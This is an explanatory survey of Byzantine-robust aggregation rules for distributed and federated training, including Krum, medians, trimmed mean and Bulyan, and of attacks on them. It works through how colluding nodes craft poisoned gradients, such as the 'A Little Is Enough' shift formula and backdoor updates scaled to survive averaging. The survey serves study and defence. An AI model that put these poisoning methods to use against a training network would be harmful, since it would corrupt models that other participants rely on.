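# Byzantine-robust aggregation and trust among untrusted nodes in decentralised machine learning

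## What nodes exchange in distributed training and what a malicious node can do

Byzantine-robust aggregation is a family of methods for training one machine-learning model on many computers when some of them may send false results. Developers divide the training because large models need more computing power, and often more data, than a single machine or owner has. One operator controls all the machines in a company's datacentre, but when training uses phones, hospital computers or volunteers' graphics cards, nobody can assume that every machine will run the agreed program on real data. Since 2017 the standard defence has been to combine the machines' contributions with a rule that limits how far a malicious minority can shift the result. Since 2025 some networks have instead exchanged text written by language models, which is filtered or verified to guard against malicious nodes.

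### Training by gradient steps

A model is a fixed recipe for turning an input into an answer, plus a long list of adjustable numbers, the parameters, that the recipe uses. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, take the example of asking whether a picture shows a cat. A cost function condenses the model's mistakes on a set of examples into one number, and learning means changing the parameters so that this number falls. The gradient shows how to change them. It has one entry per parameter, and each entry gives the direction and strength of the change that would reduce the error. (Strictly, the gradient points towards larger error, so the update subtracts it.) If xₜ stands for the parameters after t steps and gₜ for the gradient at that point, one step of training is

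xₜ₊₁ = xₜ − γ gₜ

where γ is a small number that sets the length of the step. Training repeats this a great many times.

In practice, each step estimates the gradient from only a random sample of the data. These estimates scatter around the true gradient, and an average of many independent estimates scatters less. The work is therefore easy to divide among computers, or nodes. Each node uses its own sample to compute a gradient at the same parameters, and the average of these gradients is a better estimate than any single node could have produced in the same time. Engineers call this data parallelism.

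Chen, Su and Xu (2017), in *Distributed Statistical Machine Learning in Adversarial Settings*, describe one round of distributed training. A central server sends the current parameters to every node. Each node computes the gradient on its own data and sends the result back. The server averages the gradients, uses the average to update the parameters, and starts the next round. The function that combines the nodes' gradients into one update is called the aggregation rule, and plain averaging is the simplest one.

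### Who holds the data and who combines the results

In a datacentre, the operator can move the training data between machines and look at any of it. In federated learning, the operator can do neither, because the data never leave their owners' devices and only updates to the model travel to the server. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) introduced the term in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. They had phones in mind, where useful training data include everything a person types, even passwords. Phones also have slow connections, so the paper's method lets each device take many gradient steps on its own copy of the model before it reports, which cut the number of communication rounds by a factor of 10 to 100. The server then needs the total change to each device's copy, which is called a pseudo-gradient.

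A federation of organisations typically has 2 to 100 members, while a federation of phones may draw on up to ten billion devices and select between 50 and 5,000 of them for any one round, according to *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019). At either scale the server never sees the data, so it cannot check a node's gradient by recomputing it. The data also differ between owners, because people type different things and hospitals treat different patients. This data heterogeneity makes honest gradients disagree, so a false gradient can more easily pass for an unusual honest one.

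Peer-to-peer training removes the server. *Can Decentralized Algorithms Outperform Centralized Algorithms?* (Lian, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) analyses an algorithm in which every node keeps its own copy of the model and communicates with only a few neighbours. At each step, a node computes a gradient on its own data, replaces its copy with a weighted average of its own and its neighbours' copies, and then applies the gradient. The copies gradually converge. The motive was speed, since a server that must communicate with every node becomes a bottleneck, and on slow networks the serverless version ran up to ten times faster. But without a trusted server to apply a robust aggregation rule, each honest node has to protect itself, and a malicious node can send different models to different neighbours.

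All these arrangements require each node to hold the entire model. When the model is too large for that, pipeline parallelism gives each node a few of its layers. *SENTINEL* (Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2026) describes what these nodes exchange. They send activations, the intermediate results that one group of layers passes to the next, in the forward pass, and the gradients of the error with respect to those activations in the backward pass. The next node needs these exact values to do its share of the work, so averaging them with values computed from other inputs would not restore them if they were corrupted. A small corruption in an early layer can also grow as it passes through later ones and become visible only several stages on, where an honest node may take the blame. *SENTINEL* proposes placing trusted verifier nodes between the stages. Most research on malicious nodes, though,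 concerns nodes that hold the whole model and send gradients.

### The Byzantine node

A node that misbehaves arbitrarily is called Byzantine, after *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982). Lamport had noticed that the dining philosophers problem owed much of its attention to its story, and he wanted a story for his own problem. In the paper, several generals surround a city and must agree, by messenger, whether to attack or retreat. The loyal generals follow the agreed procedure, but some generals are traitors, who "may do anything they wish".

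"The Byzantine Generals Problem" requires a procedure to ensure that all loyal generals settle on the same plan and that a small number of traitors cannot make them adopt a bad one. With ordinary messages, whose content the sender fully controls, agreement is possible only if more than two-thirds of the generals are loyal, so three generals cannot cope with even one traitor. A lieutenant who hears "attack" from the commander, and hears from the other lieutenant that the commander ordered a retreat, cannot tell which of the two is lying. The paper leaves the second requirement informal, because making it precise would mean defining a bad plan, and suggests a robust method of combining opinions, such as a majority vote.

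When training uses a trusted server, every node reports to the same place and receives the same parameters back, so agreement is automatic. The remaining problem is the bad plan, which in training means an update far from the average of the honest gradients. Robust averaging means aggregation by a rule whose output stays near that honest average whatever the malicious nodes send. Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026) state in *Byzantine Machine Learning* that every such rule requires n > 2f, where n is the number of nodes and f is the number that are Byzantine. If half the nodes send one vector and half send another, the server receives the same input whichever half is honest, so it cannot tell which vector to trust.

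A Byzantine node need not be malicious. *Fast Machine Learning with Byzantine Workers and Servers* (2019) lists software bugs, hardware defects and lost messages alongside hacked machines. The definition also covers a node that correctly computes its gradient on poisoned data, because the server still receives a harmful gradient. Dong, Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *Secure Distributed On-Device Learning Networks With Byzantine Adversaries*, give the usual argument for assuming the worst of all these nodes. A Byzantine node can do anything a lesser fault can do, so a method that withstands the Byzantine node also withstands the lesser fault. The argument is sound, but a defence built for the worst case may be cruder than necessary against a weaker attacker, and Avent and colleagues suggest that a more tailored rule might do better against poisoned data alone.

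Chen and colleagues also assume the worst case for what the attacker knows. The faulty machines have access to all the data in the system, every program that the nodes and the server run, and even the random numbers the server draws. The attacker may also control a different set of machines in each round. These assumptions rule out some shortcuts, such as averaging a randomly chosen subset of the gradients, because the attacker would know in advance which subset the server will choose.

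### Why a plain average fails

Suppose nodes 1 to n − 1 are honest and send the vectors V₁, …, Vₙ₋₁. The last node wants the average to equal some vector U of its owner's choosing. It sends

Vₙ = nU − (V₁ + … + Vₙ₋₁)

and the sum of all n vectors is then nU, so the average is U. Blanchard and colleagues proved this for every rule that multiplies the vectors by fixed non-zero weights and adds them up, which includes every weighted average. With ten nodes and a single parameter, if nine honest nodes each send 2 and the attacker wants −5, it sends −68. The total is −50 and the average is −5.

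A value of −68 among nine 2s is easy to detect, and a server could reject anything that large. Malicious nodes can make their values less conspicuous by colluding, which means sharing what they know and choosing their contributions together. To shift the average of n nodes by δ from the honest mean, each of f colluding nodes must send a vector nδ/f away from that mean. In a network of 100 nodes, a lone attacker's vector must be 100 times as far from the honest mean as the shift it wants. With twenty attackers, each vector needs to be only five times as far as the shift, and with real, heterogeneous data, some honest nodes' vectors may be that far away too.

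*Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* (2018) notes that robustness alone is easy to achieve, because a server that always outputs zero is immune to every attack, though it learns nothing. A useful aggregation rule has to follow the honest nodes closely and ignore the others, without knowing which nodes are honest. The first rules with proofs, Krum and several kinds of median, appeared in 2017 and 2018.

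### What collusion adds

Most theorems about robust aggregation rules assume that attackers can collude. Blanchard and colleagues allow their f Byzantine nodes to see the honest vectors and cooperate, as do Chen and colleagues. With at most f attackers, such a theorem limits the damage but does not rule it out, and attackers who coordinate can try to reach that limit in every round. The theorem no longer applies once there are more than f attackers. Where joining takes little money or effort, one owner can exceed f by registering many apparent nodes, known as Sybil identities.

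Nodes can also collude across rounds. Avent and colleagues distinguish nodes that coordinate within a single round from nodes that took part earlier and pass on what they learned to later participants. Work on methods that don't rely on averaging often starts by assuming a weaker attacker. Dolatabadi and colleagues, for example, first assume that malicious nodes cannot collude and relax this later, so success rates from such work should be read alongside the attacker they were measured against.

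### What the attacker wants

An attacker's crudest aim is to stop the training. An attacker who can set the average can make every step increase the loss, so the model never converges. A patient attacker may prefer a model that converges but performs somewhat worse than it should, which the other participants could blame on poor data or bad luck. Avent and colleagues classify both as untargeted attacks.

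A targeted attack, or backdoor, plants a hidden behaviour in a model and leaves its other behaviour unchanged. In *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018) give the example of an image classifier that works normally except that it labels every purple car a bird. Their attacker trains a model with the backdoor and magnifies its difference from the current shared model, so that averaging shrinks the difference back to roughly its intended size. This applies the algebra above, and the attacker does not need to know the honest updates because late in training they are small and largely cancel. One malicious participant in a single round brought the shared model to 100% accuracy on the backdoor task. In a word-prediction task with 80,000 participants, an attacker who controlled 8 of them reached 50% accuracy on the backdoor, while one who could only poison training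 data needed 400.

Robust averaging rules guarantee an update near the honest average, but a model that is close to the honest one in this sense can still contain a backdoor that makes it classify purple cars as birds. Bagdasaryan and colleagues note that Byzantine-tolerant rules are designed to ensure convergence, not integrity.

Other attackers, called free-riders, want payment or a copy of the finished model without doing the work, and do not aim to harm the model. Fraboni, Vidal and Lorenzi (2020), in *Free-rider Attacks on Model Aggregation in Federated Learning*, point out that the simplest method is to send the received model back unchanged, which a server can easily detect. Lin, Du and Liu (2019), in *Free-riders in Federated Learning*, tested methods that are harder to detect, with one free-rider among 100 nodes training a model to read handwritten digits. Random numbers of a suitable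 size had the same spread as honest updates, but an anomaly detector built for high-dimensional data still detected them. Sending the difference between the last two shared models worked better. This difference is the average of all nodes' updates from the previous round, scaled by the server's step size, and the same detector missed it when the step size was small. They countered this by adding the spread of each update to the detector's inputs. They assumed that free-riders do not collude.

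A recycled average of this kind sits close to the honest updates, so a robust rule is unlikely to exclude it. The damage is also limited. *Incentive-Based Federated Learning* (2025) reports that training usually converges with free-riders present, though the model is worse and the result is unfair to honest participants. Free-riding still matters in a network that pays for contributions, because fewer nodes will compute updates if copying pays as well.

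The research divides into two questions: whether a network can combine contributions safely without knowing which are false, and whether it can check each one and reject, or decline to pay for, the false ones. Gradients are easy to combine because they are vectors of equal length and their average is meaningful. They are hard to check when the data are private, and harder still under secure aggregation, a cryptographic technique that shows the server only the sum of the updates. The reverse is nearly true of text, since a node can read and judge an answer it receives but cannot average two paragraphs.

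## 2017–2018: the first averaging rules that tolerate malicious nodes

Suppose seven nodes are training a model with one parameter. Five are honest, and their gradients are 0.7, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.4, with a mean of 1.02. The other two collude, and both send −100. A server that takes the plain average gets about −27.8, so it moves the parameter in the wrong direction and about 27 times too far. Four papers from 2017 and 2018 proposed rules that limit this kind of damage without identifying the attackers. Most of these rules require the server to know an upper limit on f, the number of Byzantine nodes (two in this example).

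### The median and the trimmed mean

The seven gradients, in order, are −100, −100, 0.7, 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.4. The median is the middle one, 0.9. The trimmed mean drops a fixed number of values from each end and averages the rest. If the server drops two from each end, 0.7, 0.9 and 1.0 remain, and their mean is about 0.87. Both results are slightly low because the attackers' two values at the bottom shift the middle of the list downwards. But whatever the attackers send, the median stays between 0.9 and 1.1, and the trimmed mean between 0.87 and 1.17.

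Unlike the median, the trimmed mean requires the server to set a limit for f, and the limit must be correct. If the limit were set to one attacker, the server would drop one value from each end, keep one of the −100s and get −19.3.

*Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* extends both rules to real models by applying them to each parameter separately, which gives the coordinate-wise median and the coordinate-wise trimmed mean. The paper also works out what this protection costs in accuracy. Suppose each of n nodes holds s examples, all drawn from the same source, and let α = f/n be the Byzantine share. With no attackers, the error in the learned parameters shrinks like 1/√(ns), because the nodes together hold ns examples. With attackers, the trimmed mean has an error of the order of

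α/√s + 1/√(ns)

leaving out constants and logarithms. A single node working alone would have an error of about 1/√s, so the first term means that the attackers can shift the result by a fraction α of one node's error. The paper also proves that no algorithm can improve on this rate. With 100 nodes, 10,000 examples on each and 10 attackers, the two terms are equal at 0.001, so the attackers roughly double the error.

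The median has an extra term of 1/s, because the median of a lopsided distribution differs from its mean. In the same network, this term adds only 0.0001. If 10,000 nodes held 100 examples each, as phones might, it would be 0.01 and would outweigh the other terms. However, the proof for the median allows more irregular gradients than the proof for the trimmed mean, which requires extreme values to be very rare.

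These theorems suit small models better than neural networks. The proof for the median holds only if the number of nodes is more than four times the number of parameters, d. A simple digit classifier with 7,840 parameters would need over 31,000 nodes, but the paper tested such a classifier with 40. The theorem for the trimmed mean does not have this requirement, but its error bound grows in proportion to d. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary, and the rules worked well in experiments that did not meet them.

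### The geometric median

A rule can also treat each gradient as a single point in space. The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the submitted vectors:

med(V₁, …, Vₙ) = the y that minimises ‖y − V₁‖ + … + ‖y − Vₙ‖

Minimising the sum of squared distances would give the plain average. Squaring gives remote points a very large influence, most of which the geometric median removes by using unsquared distances. With one parameter, the geometric median is the ordinary median, so the example again gives 0.9.

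To reduce noise, Chen and colleagues first divide the nodes into k equal groups and average the gradients within each group. The server then takes the geometric median of the k averages. One attacker can corrupt its whole group's average, so k must be more than twice the number of attackers, f. With 15 nodes and two attackers, the server could use five groups of three, at least three of which would contain no attackers. Seven nodes can only be divided equally into one group or seven, so in the example each node is its own group.

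The proof rests on a lemma about majorities. If all but a fraction a of the points lie within distance r of some centre, and a is less than one half, then the geometric median lies within

r × 2(1 − a)/(1 − 2a)

of that centre. In the example, all five honest gradients lie within 0.4 of 1.0, and a is 2/7. The factor is 3.3, so the lemma guarantees a result within 1.33 of 1.0. The actual result, 0.9, is much closer.

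The method tolerates any f below half of n, provided that each group holds enough data for the size of the model. Its final error is of the order of √(df/N), where N is the total number of examples, against √(d/N) with no attackers. Ten attackers therefore raise the error by a factor of about three, compared with two for the trimmed mean in the network above. Chen and colleagues suspected that a better analysis could reduce the √f factor. Their proof covers only strongly convex loss functions, which are bowl-shaped with one lowest point, and a neural network's loss function is not strongly convex.

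The geometric median has no simple formula, so the server approximates it. A very long vector could make the approximation inaccurate, so the server first discards any group average longer than a set threshold.

### Krum

Krum selects one of the submitted gradients and discards the rest. Blanchard and colleagues named it after a Bulgarian khan who attacked the Byzantine Empire. They developed it from two simpler ideas that fail.

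The first is to choose the gradient with the smallest sum of squared distances to all the others. This works against one attacker, but two can defeat it by colluding. In the example, one attacker sends −100 to drag the average away, and the other sends −15.8, which is the average of all seven values. The average has the smallest sum of squared distances, so the server picks −15.8.

The second idea is to check every set of n − f gradients and average the most tightly packed one. In the example, this selects the five honest gradients and returns the correct average, 1.02. But the number of sets grows very quickly as nodes are added. In *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium*, El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault (2018) calculated that with 57 nodes, 27 of them attackers, a server checking a billion sets per second would need more than five months for a single round.

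Krum combines the two ideas by comparing each gradient only with its nearest neighbours:

1. For each gradient Vᵢ, find the n − f − 2 other gradients closest to it.
2. Add up the squared distances from Vᵢ to these neighbours. The sum is its score.
3. Use the gradient with the lowest score as the update.

With seven nodes and f = 2, Krum scores each gradient on its three nearest neighbours. The nearest to 0.9 are 1.0, 0.7 and 1.1, so its score is 0.01 + 0.04 + 0.04 = 0.09. The other honest scores are 0.11 for 1.0, 0.14 for 1.1, 0.29 for 0.7 and 0.50 for 1.4. If both attackers send −100, each has the other as a neighbour at distance zero, but its other two neighbours must be honest, so its score is over 20,000. Krum picks 0.9 because it has the lowest score. Sending −15.8 fails too, because that value would score about 835.

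Krum requires n > 2f + 2, which seven nodes and two attackers just satisfy. The proof must cover the case where Krum picks an attacker's gradient. Each honest gradient has f + 1 others outside its neighbourhood, and at least one of those is honest because there are at most f attackers. Its neighbours, including any from attackers, are therefore no further from it than some other honest gradient is, which limits its score. The attacker's gradient was picked because it scored at least as well as every honest one, so the same limit applies to its score and it must lie near honest gradients.

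The theorem promises that Krum's output points, on average, in roughly the direction of the true gradient g. It holds only if

η × √d × σ < ‖g‖

where σ is the typical noise in one coordinate of an honest gradient, √d × σ is the typical length of the noise in the whole vector, and η is a number that depends on n and f. For seven nodes and two attackers, η is about 7.3, so the noise must be less than 14% of the gradient's length. For 100 nodes and 20 attackers the limit is below 3%. The honest gradients in the example have a spread of 0.26 around a mean of 1.02, which is too noisy for the theorem, though Krum still chose well. Nodes can reduce the noise by using more examples per gradient, about three and a half times as many in this case.

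Blanchard and colleagues prove that when the conditions hold throughout training, the model reaches a region where the loss function is almost flat, though this region need not contain a good model. In *Brief Announcement*, a short summary of the work, Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues point out that earlier methods for agreeing on a vector needed about nᵈ steps, which is infeasible for a model with even a few dozen parameters, while Krum needs about n²d.

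Krum's main weakness is that it uses one node's gradient and throws away the others, so it loses the noise reduction that was a reason for using many nodes. Blanchard and colleagues therefore suggested averaging several low-scoring gradients, a variant now known as MultiKrum. In the example, averaging the five gradients with the lowest scores gives 1.02. Bareilles and colleagues analysed MultiKrum in 2026. The inventors' patent application, Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2020), *Byzantine Tolerant Gradient Descent For Distributed Machine Learning With Adversaries*, describes another compromise, in which the server takes a plain average with some probability and uses Krum otherwise. The probability of averaging falls from round to round, but in any round that uses the plain average, a single attacker can still choose the update.

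### Bulyan and the problem of many dimensions

El Mhamdi and colleagues showed that Krum and the geometric median can converge, as proven, and still produce a useless model, because both rules measure distance in a very high-dimensional space.

Suppose a model has a million parameters and two honest gradients typically differ by 0.01 on each. The distance between them is 0.01 × √1,000,000 = 10. An attacker can copy the honest average on every parameter but one and add 10 to that one. The attacker's gradient is then no further from the honest average than honest gradients typically are from each other, but its error on the chosen parameter is 1,000 times the normal disagreement. A rule based only on total distance cannot distinguish many small differences from one large one. The change an attacker can hide in a single parameter grows like √d, where d is the number of parameters, so larger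 models are more vulnerable.

Colluding attackers gain a further advantage against Krum by all sending the same vector, because the zero distances between their copies lower their scores. They don't need to see the honest gradients, since an attacker can compute its own gradient and add the error to that. Over many rounds, the false value pushes the model into a region that honest training would rarely visit, and the model may settle there.

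Bulyan is the paper's remedy. It takes its name from Julian of Ceuta, a Byzantine general who betrayed the empire, and it works in two steps:

1. Apply an existing rule such as Krum repeatedly, removing the chosen gradient each time, until n − 2f gradients have been selected.
2. For each parameter separately, find the median of the selected values and average the n − 4f values closest to it.

The second step removes the single huge error, because the poisoned value is far from the median on that parameter. El Mhamdi and colleagues prove that each parameter of the result stays within about σ/√d of the honest values, where σ now measures the noise in the whole vector. Honest values normally differ by about this much on a single parameter.

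In exchange, Bulyan tolerates fewer attackers. It needs n ≥ 4f + 3, because honest gradients must still be a majority after the first step, and the second step must have values left to average. Seven nodes can therefore tolerate only one attacker. Bulyan cannot run on the example, which has two, because the server would have to average 7 − 8 = −1 values, and tolerating two attackers takes at least eleven nodes.

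The table compares the rules by their basic conditions on n and f and omits the conditions on noise and data. The last column gives the order of the server's computation per round.

| Rule | Result in the example | Condition | Most attackers among 100 nodes | Server's work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | −27.8 | f = 0 | 0 | nd |
| Coordinate-wise median | 0.9 | n > 2f | 49 | nd |
| Coordinate-wise trimmed mean | 0.87 | n > 2f | 49 | nd |
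| Geometric median of group averages | 0.9 | n > 2f | 49 | nd + fd log³N |
| Krum | 0.9 | n > 2f + 2 | 48 | n²d |
| Bulyan, using Krum | cannot run | n ≥ 4f + 3 | 24 | n²d |

With 100 nodes, Krum and Bulyan each require about 100 times as much computation on the server as a plain average. Bulyan requires the same order of magnitude of computation as Krum because the server can compute the distances between the nodes' updates once and reuse them.

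### Why one half is the ceiling

No rule of this kind can tolerate attackers who make up half the network, because the server cannot tell which half is honest. If three nodes send 1.0 and three send −100, the right answer depends on which three are honest, but the server receives the same six numbers either way.

The argument applies to any rule whose only input is the submitted gradients. Keeping records over many rounds would not help, because half the nodes could run the agreed program faithfully on a false dataset throughout training. To tolerate malicious nodes when they make up half or more of the total, the server needs another source of information, such as its own trusted data or a way to recompute the nodes' work. El Mhamdi and colleagues trace the limit to work in statistics from 1985, and note that it also applies to a single computer when at least half of its training data are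 corrupt.

Krum's original condition allows slightly fewer malicious nodes than this limit, and Blanchard and colleagues left open whether the gap was necessary. *Byzantine Machine Learning Made Easy by Resilient Averaging of Momentums* (2022) proves that it is not, because a version of Krum that counts one more neighbour for each gradient works for every f below n/2.

However, protection weakens well before the number of attackers reaches the ceiling. The factor in Chen and colleagues' lemma is 3.3 when two-sevenths of the points are bad, 6 at 40%, and 51 at 49%. *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) gives a similar result for the modified Krum, limiting the squared distance between the output and the honest average to 6(1 + f/(n − 2f)) times the variance of the honest gradients. Among 100 nodes, this multiple is 6.75 with 10 attackers and 153 with 49, so a network may learn very little with 49 attackers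 even though it can formally survive them.

### The original experiments

The first version of the Krum paper contained only theory. The published version, *Machine Learning with Adversaries* (Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2017), added experiments on two small datasets: MNIST, which has 60,000 training images of handwritten digits, and spambase, which has 4,601 emails. The attackers crudely sent either random noise or a gradient reversed and scaled up, the kinds of outlier that are easiest to detect using Krum's distances.

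Two NIPS referees criticised the experiments in *Machine Learning with Adversaries* (2017). One objected that Krum performed far worse than plain averaging when nobody attacked, and began to help only when a third of the nodes were Byzantine. The other pointed out that each honest node computed its gradient from only three examples, with no reason given. Such small samples produce very noisy gradients, which hurts a rule that relies on a single node. The same referee noted that the test of averaging several gradients used n − f of them, which assumes that the server knows exactly how many attackers there are.

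*Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning* tested a subtler fault, in which Byzantine nodes computed their gradients correctly but on mislabelled MNIST pictures, so the gradients had moderate values. Each digit y was relabelled as 9 − y. In another test, each node trained a complete model and reported it once, and the Byzantine node used random labels. The table gives the percentage accuracy on new pictures.

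| Model and network | Plain average, no attack | Plain average, attacked | Median, attacked | Trimmed mean, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, 2 of 40 nodes Byzantine | 88.0 | 76.8 | 87.2 | 86.9 |
| Convolutional neural network, 1 of 10 Byzantine | 94.3 | 77.3 | 87.4 | 90.7 |
| Logistic regression, one report per node, 1 of 10 Byzantine | 91.8 | 83.7 | 89.0 | not tested |

Under plain averaging, one node in ten with mislabelled data lowered the neural network's accuracy by 17 points. The trimmed mean recovered most of the loss and the median somewhat less. For the simpler model, both rules came within about one point of training without attackers. But these attackers did not collude or adjust their gradients to the rule in use, and they made up at most a tenth of the network. The experiments therefore provide little evidence of how the rules perform when nearly half the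 nodes are malicious.

El Mhamdi and colleagues designed the single-parameter error described above to attack the rules themselves. They tested it against Krum and a simplified geometric median that must choose one of the submitted gradients. They used MNIST and CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. On MNIST, with 30 honest nodes and 27 attackers, the attack stopped after 50 rounds, but both rules were still producing ineffective models 950 rounds later. On CIFAR-10, with 21 honest nodes and 18 attackers, the attack continued throughout. After 1,000 rounds, Krum's accuracy was down by 33%, and the simplified median had never produced a useful model.

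With the attackers reduced to 9 of 39 nodes, the most that Bulyan allows, Bulyan did as well on MNIST and CIFAR-10 as a plain average of the honest gradients alone. Krum and the simplified median still failed on MNIST with large training steps. With steps a fifth of the size, they withstood the attack, but training was much slower. Bulyan also slowed training when there were no attackers, but the slowdown was small once each node used about 24 images per gradient on MNIST or 36 on CIFAR-10.

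### What the proofs assume

All four papers assume that honest nodes draw their data from the same source. Their gradients then differ only by chance, so a gradient far from the others is probably false. This assumption fails in federated learning, where nodes hold different kinds of data. Suppose three honest nodes send the gradients (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The average moves all three parameters by a third. The coordinate-wise median is (0, 0, 0), so the model learns nothing even though all three nodes are honest. Krum would use one node's gradient and discard the other two.

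The second assumption is that the noise in honest nodes' gradients is small compared with the true gradient. This becomes harder to satisfy during training, because the true gradient shrinks towards zero as the model improves, while the noise from random sampling need not shrink. If the gradient becomes ten times smaller and the noise in each example stays the same, every node needs 100 times as many examples to keep the same ratio of noise to gradient. Blanchard and colleagues acknowledge that once the gradient is small enough, Byzantine nodes can use the noise to bias the server's choice. *A Little Is Enough* (2019) presented an attack that exploits this weakness by sending false gradients that stay within the spread of the honest ones.

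Krum, Bulyan, the trimmed mean and Chen and colleagues' grouping method also rely on the server's limit for f. Chen and colleagues suggest estimating it from records of past failures. That is reasonable for faulty hardware, which breaks down at a fairly steady rate, but an attacker can behave well until the estimate is low and then attack.

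## 2019–2021: coordinated attacks that stay within the honest spread

The two attackers in the seven-node example sent −100, a value no honest node would produce. Suppose both send 0.7 instead, the same as the lowest honest gradient. The server now receives three values of 0.7, along with 0.9, 1.0, 1.1 and 1.4, and no value looks out of place. The trimmed mean is still 0.87, but Krum does worse than before. The three nearest neighbours of each 0.7 are the other two 0.7s, at distance zero, and 0.9, at a squared distance of 0.04, so each 0.7 scores 0.04. Krum's previous choice, 0.9, still scores 0.09. Krum therefore picks 0.7, which is 31% below the honest mean of 1.02.

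The table adds a case where the attackers do not coordinate, so one sends 0.7 and the other 1.4, the highest honest value.

| Rule | Both send −100 | Both send 0.7 | One sends 0.7, the other 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | −27.8 | 0.93 | 1.03 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| Coordinate-wise trimmed mean | 0.87 | 0.87 | 1.0 |
| Krum | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.9 |

Without coordination, the two errors largely cancel and every rule gives a reasonable answer. Collusion makes the errors point the same way, which hurts all four rules. It hurts Krum most, because identical values lower each other's scores. The attackers cannot drag Krum below 0.7 in this example, because the honest value of 0.7 would then score better than theirs, but a result of 0.7 is still harmful if it recurs in every round.

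### A Little Is Enough

*A Little Is Enough*, by Moran Baruch, Gilad Baruch and Yoav Goldberg, turned this idea into a general attack in 2019. The attack can do harm with values close to the honest ones, which earlier work had assumed was impossible. It also doesn't need access to every honest node's data, which earlier work had assumed attackers had. The attackers compute honest gradients on their own data and pool them to estimate the mean μ and standard deviation σ of each parameter's gradient across the honest nodes. Then they all send μ + zσ, or μ − zσ, for every parameter, where z is a small number.

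To choose z, the attackers try to control the median. They need a majority on their side of it, so some honest nodes must happen to lie even further out than they do. The number required is

s = ⌊n/2 + 1⌋ − f

where the brackets mean rounding down. The attackers then take the largest z that satisfies

φ(z) < (n − f − s)/(n − f)

where φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below z standard deviations. With 50 nodes and 24 attackers, s is 2. The right-hand side is 24/26, or 0.923, and z is about 1.43. Counting inwards from the outer end, the server finds two honest values and then 24 identical false ones, which fill places 3 to 26. The median of 50 values is the average of the 25th and 26th, so it equals whatever the attackers sent.

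The first version of *A Little Is Enough* used (n − s)/n on the right-hand side, which gives 1.75 for the same network. A referee for the NeurIPS conference, which published the paper, suggested the form with n − f, which *Byzantines can also Learn from History* (2022) also uses. That form is correct because only the 26 honest values follow the normal distribution. At 1.75 standard deviations, the attackers could expect only one honest node to be further out, but they need two.

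The formula is a poor guide to how far attackers should shift their values when there are fewer of them. For 51 nodes and 12 attackers, a network used in the paper's experiments, it gives 0.36 standard deviations, but the attackers in those experiments shifted their values by 1 or 1.5. *FedSECA* (2024) found the computed value ineffective in its setting and chose one slightly above 1 by trial.

A shift of one standard deviation on every parameter is hard for Krum to detect, because honest gradients are just as far from the mean. Suppose each honest gradient varies independently by σ on each of d parameters. The squared distance between two honest gradients is then about 2dσ², because both deviate from the mean. If a false gradient is shifted by zσ on every parameter, its squared distance from an honest one is about (1 + z²)dσ², which is also 2dσ² when z = 1. With 50 nodes, including 10 attackers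 that all send the same false gradient, Krum adds up 38 squared distances for each gradient and selects the one with the lowest total. An honest gradient scores about 76dσ². A false one has nine copies at distance zero and 29 honest neighbours, so it scores about 58dσ² and is selected.

*A Little Is Enough* tested the attack on CIFAR-10 with a small neural network that reached 59.6% accuracy without an attack. One node in five was Byzantine, and z was 1. The attack cut that accuracy by 66% under Krum, 52% under Bulyan, and 45% under a version of the trimmed mean that averages the values nearest the median. With one node in twenty Byzantine, accuracy under Krum still fell by 33%. The published version of the paper reports that colluding nodes, making up less than 25% of the total, could halve accuracy on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which contains photographs similar to CIFAR-10's in 100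 classes.

Plain averaging did best, losing 28%. It keeps every honest gradient, so when a fifth of the nodes shift their values by one standard deviation, the average moves by only a fifth of a standard deviation. But a server cannot simply return to plain averaging, because one attacker can send −100 while the others stay within the honest spread. Whoever runs the server would have to guess which attack to defend against.

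One NeurIPS referee of *A Little Is Enough* asked whether showing that defences fail outside their stated assumptions was a tautology, and wanted more analysis of when the honest gradients are too noisy. Another thought three models on small datasets were too little evidence, and noted that the paper had not tested DRACO, a 2018 defence that has several nodes compute the same gradients and corrects errors by comparing them. A third pointed out that the paper did not say whether the 12 attackers in its evaluation could see the honest nodes' data. If they could, the experiments did not support the claim that the attack works without such access.

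### How small errors add up

A rule that checks each round separately is unlikely to detect a small, consistent shift. Suppose that in each round the update to one parameter has a random error of about 1, and the attackers add a bias of 0.1, only a tenth of that error. Random errors partly cancel, so after 100 rounds they add up to about 10, and the bias also adds up to 10. After 10,000 rounds, the random errors add up to about 100 and the bias to 1,000.

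In real training, the true gradient grows as the parameter drifts from its best value, and it opposes the drift until it cancels the bias. If the loss is quadratic with curvature μ (not the mean μ used above), the gradient at distance x from the minimum is μx. A bias b therefore holds the model at a distance of b/μ, which is larger when the curvature is smaller, and the loss there is b²/(2μ) above its minimum. More training does not help, because the model has already settled at that point.

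Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2021), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, proved that a whole class of methods has this problem. Their theorem covers any method whose result would stay the same if the server shuffled the nodes' names in every round. Krum, Bulyan, the medians and the trimmed mean all belong to this class, because they use only the current round's gradients and do not care who sent them. For any such method, there is a bowl-shaped training problem on which the final loss exceeds the minimum by at least the order of

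δσ²/μ

where δ is the Byzantine share of the nodes and σ is the noise in an honest gradient. The proof needs enough attackers, but the number required grows only with the logarithm of the number of rounds.

Defences can counter these attacks by using what each node sent in earlier rounds. An honest node's errors change direction from round to round, so a colluder that always shifts its gradients the same way becomes detectable over time. Averaging each node's gradients over time, known as momentum, makes this consistent shift easier to detect, and it became the main defence against these attacks. It works only if the same nodes remain Byzantine throughout. Chen and colleagues had allowed the attacker to control a different set of nodes in each round, and Karimireddy and colleagues note that against such an attacker the lower limit applies to every method, with or without memory.

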